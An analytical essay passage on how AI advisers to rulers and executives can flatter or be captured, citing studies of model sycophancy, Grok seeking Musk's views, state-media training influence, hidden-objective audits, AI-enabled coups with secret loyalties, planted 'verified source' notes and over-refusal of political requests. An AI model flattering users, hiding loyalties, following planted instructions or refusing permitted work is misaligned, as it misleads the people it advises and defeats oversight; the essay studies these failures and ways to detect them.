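Raters can favor flattering answers without being vain, because someone who doesn't know a subject well will find an answer more convincing if it fits what she already thinks. Prendergast's boss had the same problem when he could judge a scout's report only by comparing it with his own estimate.

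An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

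An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. If its share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, even though nobody has told the model to flatter and both signals measure something worth having.

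OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no pre-release test for it. The update did well on the tests OpenAI did run, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing the update on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI said in its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

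Asking users whether they like a model is a poor test for flattery, because people like being flattered. A king who kept the astrologer he most enjoyed hearing would have made the same mistake. OpenAI's account is good evidence that the update made the model more sycophantic, since the company had no reason to invent an embarrassing failure. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

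Models can be sycophantic without being trained on ratings. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions together with a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average, and none did so less than 46.6 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the four options would have given 25 per cent. Two of the models, OPT and Pythia, had been trained only to predict text, not on ratings. They may have agreed because, in ordinary writing, the answer a person names is usually a good clue to the right one.

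Wang and colleagues also examined the internal processing of two of the models and found similar patterns in both. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and they worked out which answer it would have given if it had stopped at each one. When the user gave no opinion, a version of Meta's Llama came to favor the correct answer in the later layers. With a wrong opinion, the correct answer never gained a strong lead, and the model favored the user's answer from about the nineteenth layer. Since the model could answer correctly when the user gave no opinion, the error did not come from a lack of knowledge.

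### How much models flatter, and what it does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured flattery on questions with no established correct answer. They tested eleven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 accounts of quarrels from Reddit, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts. They counted how often the models endorsed the user's action, excluding replies that took no side.

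On the requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48 per cent more often than people did. Reddit users had judged the writer wrong in every quarrel, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful or dishonest acts. In one of these cases, a user had suggested copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it.

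The human answers came largely from strangers on the internet, who had nothing to gain by pleasing the person asking. A king's courtiers would presumably have endorsed his actions more often than strangers. The comparison shows that the models flattered more than a disinterested person, but it doesn't show whether they flattered more than a ruler's existing advisers.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how flattery affects people, in experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. Those whose model took their side rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imaginary quarrel. People also rated the flattering replies as better,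 trusted the model more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. This gives providers a commercial reason not to reduce flattery.

These results partly support Yarhi-Milo's warning that a president may not discount praise from software that appears to have no ambitions. Flattery influenced people more when they thought their adviser was objective, and some described a model that merely echoed them as "fair" or "honest". But in one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. The label made no significant difference to how far the reply swayed their judgement, although people said they trusted the AI less.

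The effect resembles the one in the survey of chief executives, though a quarrel with a friend is very different from a decision about war, and a president has staff who can object. Cheng and colleagues assigned the flattery at random, so they can say that it caused the change.

A provider can also increase sycophancy by making a model friendlier. Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the test. Warm training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, by 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and by 12.1 points when the user also expressed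 emotion.

The extra errors did not come from general damage to the models. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style, and these made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. Instructing a model to be warm, with no extra training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

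Nobody had trained these models to agree with users. People who write warmly probably tend to avoid contradicting their readers, and the models seem to have learned both habits together. Ibrahim and colleagues used a simple training method, and providers with more elaborate methods may be able to make a model both warm and accurate. But a ministry that asks for a pleasant chatbot may get one that agrees with users more than the ministry wanted.

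### Have newer models improved?

Providers have worked on reducing flattery since 2025, and some newer models flatter less. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in its model Claude Sonnet 5 compared with the earlier Sonnet 4.6, but it had a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though the reservation makes the report more believable. It also points to the risk that a model rewarded for disagreeing will learn to discourage every plan, which would be no more informative to a ruler than constant approval.

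In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, independent researchers Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and had the user endorse a wrong answer by saying, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure." Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no more wrong answers than it did without the claim. Most of the others gave more, though a wrong answer from a "verified" source usually misled them further. Seo and colleagues found that larger models adopted wrong opinions less often than small ones but were no better at correcting their own mistakes when a user suggested another wrong answer.

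These tests use factual questions, and a model that sticks to correct answers on trivia might still praise a bad plan. The eleven models in Cheng and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, so its 49 per cent figure does not measure the models that presidents and chief executives could use in late 2026.

### Does rank make a difference?

Wang and colleagues tested whether models agree more with users who claim expertise. The user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced student of the subject, or in some cases a professor, and then gave a wrong answer. Within each model, the claimed level of expertise changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points. The models' internal activity patterns for beginners and experts largely overlapped, which suggests that the models made little use of the claim of expertise. Seo and colleagues got a similar result with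 larger models. Whether a wrong opinion came from an expert or a non-expert changed the models' accuracy by two points at most.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, tested the rank of a person cited in the prompt rather than the user's rank, and found a large effect. They gave three small models questions from American medical licensing exams, with a hint that someone "thinks the answer is B". That person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician, and always recommended the same wrong answer. The first-year student's hint had almost no effect. With the physician's hint, the three models got only 15, 29 and 34 per cent right on questions that they had all answered correctly without a hint.

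In one case, Google's Gemma model correctly worked out that a diabetic patient's urine should contain little bicarbonate, but then chose the physician's answer that the level would be high.

Giving a physician's opinion more weight than a student's is sensible, because physicians are usually right more often. But the hints in this experiment were always wrong, so following them could only make the models' answers worse. The experiment therefore shows strong deference to expertise, and far too much of it in cases like Gemma's. It does not show flattery, because nobody in the conversation wanted to be pleased. If a general's mistaken report misled a king's adviser in the same way, we would call the adviser gullible.

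Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a Columbia University master's thesis, studied deference between two copies of GPT-4.1-nano. Each copy rated the mood of a film review, saw the other's rating and could then change its own. In a pilot, Barkett gave the copies different credentials, such as a doctorate and years of experience. The copy with the weaker credentials deferred only 6 percentage points more often than the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. He then called one copy the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement took precedence. With these labels, the junior moved towards the senior's rating in 59 per cent of trials, while the senior moved towards the junior's in 24 per cent.

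Barkett's explanation is that models respond more to instructions about whose opinion should count than to signs of status. This fits the way providers train them, because following instructions is much of what raters reward. It would also explain why "I am an expert" has so little effect when a user says it, since the statement doesn't instruct the model to defer.

Actual ability also mattered in Barkett's experiments, and a senior title mainly affected the stronger model. When he paired GPT-4.1-nano with an older and weaker model, the weaker one gave way in about three-quarters of trials whatever its title. Making the stronger model the senior partner reduced how often it gave way from 76 to 37 per cent of trials.

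*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a conversation between a boss and a subordinate. Six models acted out conversations in which one character tried to change the mind of another of different rank, such as a chief financial officer and an accountant or a judge and a lawyer. With GPT-5 in both roles, the higher-ranking character succeeded 18.2 per cent of the time and the lower-ranking one 15.7 per cent. For Qwen 2.5, one of the smaller models, the gap was 5.9 percentage points. Higher-ranking characters were also slightly more successful at getting the other to go along with a harmful request.

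Here the model was playing an accountant, and real accountants sometimes give way to their bosses, so some of the effect may come from the model playing the role realistically. A chief executive who asks a model for advice normally addresses it as an assistant, not as a junior employee.

Together, the experiments suggest that models defer to rank when it belongs to an outside expert whose opinion bears on the question, or when someone has told them whose judgement comes first. They give much less weight to a user's own description of himself. A president's title alone is therefore less likely to corrupt the advice he gets than a system prompt, perhaps written by a contractor, stating that the president's judgement takes precedence.

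A model might also treat a real president differently from an anonymous "expert" because its training data may include so much about him. Bacon advised kings to hide their preferences from their counsellors, but a president whose speeches are in the training data can't hide his. A model that knows who is asking could lean towards his known opinion before he states it. Training on documents about people can change how a model treats them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on invented documents about the people who use AI. The copies trained on documents about exploitative users trusted people less and were less sycophantic. Nobody seems to have tried the same experiment with documents about a head of state.

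### Leading questions

The wording of a question can matter more than the rank of the person who asks it. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, "I am very sure that the answer is X" swayed models more than "I am not very sure". The wording that swayed them most was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it reduced accuracy from 57 to 28 per cent. Part of this drop may come from models taking the question literally, since the user has just said what "we" think. The next most damaging wording attributed the wrong answer to an expert in the field and lowered accuracy by 16 points.

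Powerful people may therefore invite agreement without mentioning their position. Kelly See's experiments showed that people made to feel powerful become more confident. Vijjini and colleagues cite research in which leaders of small groups said "we" more and "I" less than other members. A chief executive who writes "we're confident this acquisition will work" uses two of the wordings that swayed models most. No experiment has compared the questions that executives and their employees really ask, so this is only a plausible guess.

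The role a model is told to play can also affect how often it agrees with users. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model told to act as a casual friend agreed with users on disputed topics 93 per cent of the time, whichever side they took. It agreed 5 per cent of the time without that role, and 2 per cent when told to act as an expert giving an honest assessment. An official who chats with a model as if it were a friend may therefore get much more agreement than a colleague who asks it for an assessment.

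Leading questions probably explain why South Korean politicians got opposite answers from Gemini about their president's cabinet meetings, though none of these experiments used their questions. Gemini might have agreed with a politician because he stated his opinion, which is sycophancy. Kumar and Chopra cite research that found more sycophancy after assertions than after questions, and more still when the user claimed to be certain. But a politician could also have chosen a question whose honest answer suited him, and even a completely honest model would have given him that answer.

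### Answering without knowing

A model can also mislead a ruler by answering when it does not know, even if he has given no hint of what he wants to hear. Training can encourage this too. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model scores best by always guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the model should guess only when its answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

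Suppose a ruler asks a model 100 questions and it can correctly answer 60 of them. Its guessing rate is the share of the other 40 that it answers anyway. The table shows the effect of four hypothetical guessing rates, assuming every guess is wrong.

| Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Times it says "I don't know" | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 75% |
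| 10% | 4 | 36 | 94% |
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 100% |

A ruler may therefore be able to rely on one model much more than on another that knows just as much. If a model guesses half the time and half its guesses are wrong, a quarter of its answers are wrong, and the wording may not show which ones.

A model can have a low guessing rate without being candid, because one that answered "I don't know" to everything would never guess. Kalbu and his colleagues are said to have hidden bad omens from Sennacherib in a similar way, by calling them obscure. A ruler would need to know how many questions a model gets right as well as how often it guesses.

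## Who could capture an AI adviser?

A ruler's AI adviser could be captured by the provider that trains it, a government with power over the provider, the ruler's staff, or outsiders who plant material for it to read. The ruler can also make it repeat his own views. The public evidence is strongest for capture by providers and governments. There seems to be no published case of aides rigging a president's or prime minister's AI model, though it would take them little effort.

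### The provider

A provider can make its AI favour a person or a product through the training data, the ratings, the written rules or the system prompt, and the change reaches every user at once. The best-documented examples concern Elon Musk's Grok, partly because it answers questions in public on X, the social network he also owns.

In February 2025 users noticed that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was ignoring search results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI for changing the system prompt without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had thought the change would help, and that xAI reversed it once users reported it (The Decoder, 2025, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from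 misinformation claims*). In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and promised to publish its system prompts (*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*). If xAI's explanations are true, a single employee could change what Grok told all its users about a president, and users noticed before the company did.

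In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, and people found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". Another user who tried a similar question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison instead asked whom *one* should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

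The system prompt did not mention Musk's views, though it did instruct the model to assume that media opinions were biased. Willison guessed that the model had connected two facts, that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and so searched for what Musk or the company had said, to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the system prompt requiring independent analysis. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI had earlier said the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the model itself.

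xAI had a motive to give an innocent explanation, but Willison had reached it first and had no such motive. If it is right, nobody ordered Grok to consult Musk. Grok behaved like the scout in Prendergast's theory, who finds out what the boss thinks before he reports. The difference is that the "boss" was the model's owner, and the person asking the question might have been anyone, including a president.

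In November 2025 Grok rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein, and named him the greatest person in modern history, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions worded to trick the model. Many of the posts disappeared, and xAI answered Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies". By that Friday Grok had stopped replying to questions that compared Musk with other people, according to Moore, writing for the radio station LBC.

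Musk's explanation is weak. Some users were certainly trying to get absurd answers, but asking who is the greatest person in modern history is not a trick question, and the praise began within days of an update to the model. This does not show that anyone at xAI trained Grok to admire him, since the model could have learned to do so from his admirers' posts.

Praise this crude would not mislead a president for long. If Grok slightly favoured Musk's rockets when a defence minister asked about launch contracts, the bias would be much harder to notice and worth far more to Musk. About a month after this episode, Musk was in the room when Trump questioned Grok about his presidency.

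### Governments

Governments can tell providers what their models may generate. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state.

The American government uses its power as a customer to influence how language models behave. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director, explains how agencies should apply it. The language models that agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The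 memorandum exempts national security systems, where some of the most important advice is given, but encourages agencies to apply the rules there too.

Parts of the memorandum would help an agency detect capture by someone else. They let the agency ask the vendor for the system prompt and for any changes to the model that a reseller made or a foreign government's rules required. But the administration also decides what counts as neutral. In August 2026 EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, and three other organisations objected to similar terms that the General Services Administration had drafted for federal contracts. The draft did not define words such as "objectivity" and let the government judge models by its own tests. A vendor that failed could lose its contract and have to pay to remove the model. The groups warned that developers might adjust their models to suit whoever was in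 office.

The agency then issued terms that would take effect on 19 October and included changes some industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Separately, the White House memorandum requires agencies to write both principles into new contracts until it expires in December 2027. EPIC objects to what such terms would allow, but it does not name a vendor that has changed a model to please the administration. If a vendor did so, it would mislead people including the president's own officials.

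In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, proposed a policy against AI companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls this concern speculative, but he thinks a study published the same month found a real problem.

The study was the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and its money comes from a trust that Meta funded. In March 2026 its researchers asked ten models from six companies, including one Meta model, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about political leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan,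 Britain and the United States). The researchers made each request five times, in English and from Australia.

The models refused 34 per cent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about the freer ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand and cited the Thai law against insulting him, which does not apply in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, in reply to a request about Turkey's president, that it could not make protest flyers about any political figure in any country, although it made them about Trump and King Charles every time.

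This does not mean that the models preferred autocrats. The researchers also asked for yes-or-no opinions, and the models refused 41 per cent of these requests for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They were also more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against the restrictive ones, but 57 per cent of those answers mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 per cent for the freer countries. Much of the difference may come from concern for a protester's safety, a concern that makes little sense when the user is in Australia.

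DeepSeek's two models were a clearer case. One gave favourable opinions of China's leaders and institutions all 60 times it answered, and the other did so 84 per cent of the time. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so we would expect this if China's rules were working.

The Oversight Board used only a few prompts and could not tell whether the refusals came from training data, later training or deliberate restrictions. Models also varied widely. A foreign minister is more likely to want an assessment of the Saudi crown prince than a limerick about him, and a model that refuses to write the limerick might still give a frank assessment. A softened assessment would be a greater danger to the minister than a refusal, because the minister can see a refusal, but the study did not test for softening.

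A government can also influence a model that it neither regulates nor buys, by filling the web with its own text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a large public collection of Chinese training text with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6 per cent of the documents shared long passages with that news, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a provider that blocked those sites would still miss most of them.

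They then gave extra training to an open model that had seen little Chinese. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders, commercial models described a regime more favourably in the local language if the state controlled more of the media.

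The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, but together with the training experiment it makes a good case that state media affects models. When Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated parts of the study with newer models, all of them still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional, but governments now have a reason to try it on purpose.

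### Staff

An aide can capture an AI adviser without changing the model, for example by writing its system prompt. An instruction such as "The president has approved this plan, so concentrate on how to carry it out" would remove most of the objections from an answer, and the president would see only his own question and the reply. Grok's many users noticed when an employee changed its instructions, but a private system with a dozen users has far fewer people who could notice such a change.

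An aide can also choose the documents. Suppose a president asks whether a rebel army will surrender, and the odds are even before anyone reads the reports. There are five independent reports, each from a source that is right 80 per cent of the time. Three predict surrender and two predict resistance. The two pairs of opposing reports cancel out, which leaves one report and an 80 per cent chance of surrender. If an aide leaves out the two that predict resistance, the model sees three reports that agree, and

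chance of surrender = 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98 per cent.

An aide who can edit the folder of reports an AI model reads can bias its advice by leaving some out, even if the remaining reports are genuine and the model reasons correctly from them. The aide needs only edit permission, whereas Sejanus needed soldiers to control the emperor Tiberius's letters.

Staff have a third opportunity when they summarise the model's answer, because a busy president may never see the full version. An aide can also keep asking the same question until he gets the answer he wants, since the model's answers vary. If 30 per cent of them support his favourite policy, asking five times gives him an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one that does. He can then pass on that answer and truthfully say it came from the AI.

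### Outsiders

An outsider can plant a hidden instruction, such as an order to recommend a certain company, or a false statement on a web page that a model may read while answering. Providers train models to ignore instructions from documents, but this training does not help a model to recognise false statements.

In their trivia experiment, Kumar and Chopra also added a note that gave a false answer and attributed it to "the verified source". In seven of the eight models, the note reversed between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers that the model had got right without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the exception. In the five models where they varied the note's wording, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and "verified" changed the most.

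They also found two patterns of internal activity in some of the models, one linked to claims by a source and the other to claims by the user, and suppressed each in turn. In three models, suppressing the source pattern reduced agreement with the false note by 64 to 78 percentage points, while suppressing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11. A provider could therefore train a model to stop flattering its users and still leave it likely to accept false claims in documents. Suppressing the source pattern also reduced agreement by 20 to 31 points when the note was in a system message or a retrieved document, where an aide could easily put it.

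A model should usually believe a verified source, but in this experiment the word "verified" was enough to persuade the models, even though they had no way to check it. Kumar and Chopra gave the models the notes directly, so they did not test the whole attack. An outsider would first have to write a page that the model's search would find when the ruler asked his question.

Some people are trying to influence AI models by planting false stories online. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, in about a third of its tests. A later academic study found that chatbots did this in only 5 per cent of answers, mostly on subjects that better sources had not covered. A planted page probably works best on an obscure question, such as the loyalties of a minor foreign general. A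 president may well ask an AI model this kind of question because nobody on his staff knows the answer.

### The principal's own echo

Many AI services keep notes on a user's earlier conversations and add them to the model's input before the next question. Users can also write standing instructions. A chief executive who tells a model to be brief, positive and loyal to her strategy has asked for flattery. Even if she writes no instructions, the notes may record that she favours a merger, so her opinion is already in the model's input when she later asks a carefully neutral question about the merger.

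Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. Models tended to agree with users more when given this history, and summaries of the user kept in memory produced some of the largest increases. The sample was small and probably included no rulers. But rulers and executives have strong opinions and may use the same model for years, so its memory would contain many of their opinions for it to agree with.

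An adviser that only repeats the listener's opinion does the most harm when the listener takes it for a second opinion. Suppose an executive is 60 per cent sure that a merger will work, and believes her AI model is an independent adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time. If it agrees with her, she should by her own reasoning become 86 per cent sure. If it agrees twice more on later days and she counts each answer as new evidence, she reaches 99 per cent. If the model was only repeating her opinion, she should still be 60 per cent sure.

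When a ruler or executive sets up a model to justify whatever they want, nobody else controls the advice, so this is capture only if their interests differ from the public's. A president who does this and then cites the model as neutral has captured it at the public's expense, but an executive who does it without noticing has mainly deceived herself.

### Puppets and delusions

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators have particular reason to fear AI. He imagines a security system that warns a dictator at night that his defence minister plans to kill him in the morning, and requests permission to strike first. The dictator cannot check the warning in time, so he must either trust the system and become its puppet or risk being killed. Harari thinks it would be harder for an AI to take over a democracy, where power is spread among courts, parliaments and newspapers,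 than to manipulate one suspicious man. He compares the dictator to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who came under the influence of his guard commander, Sejanus.

Much of this danger is older than AI. Macro, the guard commander, gave Tiberius false evidence against innocent people. A dictator can also set two AI systems against each other, as he would two police chiefs, if the systems do not rely on the same informers. Harari's argument is strongest when one system controls all the surveillance and the decision is urgent. But an elected president with minutes to respond to a missile warning would be in much the same position as a dictator, because no court or parliament could act in time.

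In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI can mislead a dictator without anyone manipulating it. They reason that AI learns from data and people in a dictatorship hide what they think, so a system trained on censored posts and cautious reports will make the population look content. The dictator then keeps his policy, people go on hiding their anger, and the next round of data reinforces the mistake. They were responding to people, including Harari in earlier work, who had suggested that AI might help dictators by making sense of more information than any central planner could. Democracies have their own problems with AI, but elections and a free press make their leaders more likely to hear bad news.

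They wrote before ChatGPT appeared, and Waight and colleagues have since found some evidence for the argument. A Chinese leader who asks a model about his government in Chinese may get a version of what his own Publicity Department wrote. But whether AI makes a dictator more deluded depends largely on where its data come from, and the argument is much weaker for data that don't come from frightened people. Satellites can measure the lights of a city or the crops in a field whatever the local governor reports, and an AI analysis of the images might have shown Mao that the 1958 harvest was smaller than reported.

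### Hidden loyalties

The incidents with Grok look accidental or clumsy. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn of a more deliberate kind of capture, in which a company's leaders, or officials with power over the company, have a model trained to serve them secretly. The model would give ordinary advice almost all the time and favour them only when something important was at stake. If the company then used it to help build the next model, the new model might inherit that loyalty. *AI-Enabled Coups* presents this as a future risk.

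An experiment at Anthropic suggests how hard such a model would be to detect. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim, exploiting errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training, was closer to flattery than to loyalty. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. A government that rents a model over the internet usually has only the fourth team's access.

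### Would anyone notice?

Defenders of AI advice can reply that a captured model is much easier to expose than a captured courtier. The Spartans could not send a thousand test questions to Delphi to find out whether someone had bribed the priestess. Willison spent $22.50 and asked one question to catch Grok consulting its owner's opinions, and the Oversight Board collected 13,524 answers from rival models. Competitors have a reason to publicise each other's failures, and customers who distrust one provider can switch. xAI changed Grok within days each time users complained.

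This is a good reply for models the public can use, but it is much less reassuring about a president's private system, whose instructions and documents outsiders never see. A model could pass every public test and still give the president captured advice because an aide had chosen the documents it was given. Public testers also tend to find crude or funny examples, such as a claim that Musk could beat a heavyweight boxer, and we know little about the biases nobody thought to test.

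Competition helps only if the competitors have different faults. A president who suspected that one model had learned from Chinese state media could switch to another, but Messing found the same difference between Chinese and English answers in every current model he tested. Customers may also choose the model that flatters them, which people preferred in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

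## Which of the courts' checks would work on AI?

Most of the courts' checks would work at least partly on AI. Known-answer tests and scoring work better on AI models than they did on courtiers, because asking a model thousands of questions costs little. A ruler or executive can hide their wishes from a model with little more than a change of wording. Panels of models are a weaker check than they look, because different models often make the same mistakes. Outside inspectors now work inside two leading AI companies, but they do not seem to examine flattery.

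### Parallel panels

Two AI models can easily be kept from conferring by running them in separate conversations. The Song court's two observatories managed to coordinate their reports despite the locked palace gates. But the astronomers also copied from the same almanac, and AI models have learned from many of the same books and web pages, so they may repeat the same errors without conferring.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so if two models both erred at random, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time. On average, when both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Errors overlapped slightly more between models from the same company. They also overlapped more between more accurate models,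 even from different companies, so a ruler who consults the two best models may get two advisers with unusually similar faults. Some of the overlap probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

Shared errors make voting less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models from American, Chinese and Canadian companies on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, but the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. Giving the weakest models equal votes probably lowered the majority's score too.

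At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. But each question had four options, so at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

A standard formula shows how little a large panel can add. If every pair of advisers has errors with correlation ρ, then

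number of independent advisers that *n* advisers are worth = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, thirty answers are worth 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.7. The correlation may be different for larger models, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect it to be much lower.

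Bryson said in October 2026 that when an answer is not easy to get, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries and with different sources of knowledge. The Colombian results suggest that this may not help much with factual mistakes. When Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they gave the same answers, the models clustered by ability rather than by maker, and one from the Chinese company Z.AI was grouped with the best ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

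Bryson's advice is better as a defence against capture. American and Chinese providers answer to different governments, so if their models disagree about Taiwan, a president learns that at least one answer needs checking. But she also warns of espionage, and a president who sends a secret question to a foreign company may reveal it to that company's government. The president's staff could avoid this by downloading a foreign model and running it on their own computers.

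A better way to choose a panel is to measure how differently the models behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program. If two models' answers shrink much further when compressed together than separately, the models write in similar patterns. After adjusting for the answers' length and mix of characters, they used this measure to pick varied panels of five models. Under majority vote, these panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests than equally capable panels. The gain is modest, but a ministry can get it without knowing how the models were trained.

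Several copies of one model don't work as a panel, because they share the same training and faults. Suppose a model answers a certain question wrongly 70 per cent of the time. If five copies vote, the majority will be wrong 84 per cent of the time, and with a hundred copies it will almost always be wrong. If the copies give different answers, that does at least show that the model is uncertain.

A panel of models is therefore useful mainly when their answers differ. If three different models give the same answer, a ruler should become only slightly more confident in it, and if one gives a different answer, someone should find out why.

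### Known-answer tests

Croesus tested each oracle with one question. A ministry can ask a model ten thousand questions overnight and repeat them whenever the provider changes the model. It can also test for flattery by presenting each of several hundred plans twice, once as the minister's and once as a rival's.

Suppose the model approves 60 per cent of the plans when they are the minister's and 45 per cent when they are the rival's. With ten plans, this gap could easily be luck. With 400, luck would produce a gap this large less than once in ten thousand tries.

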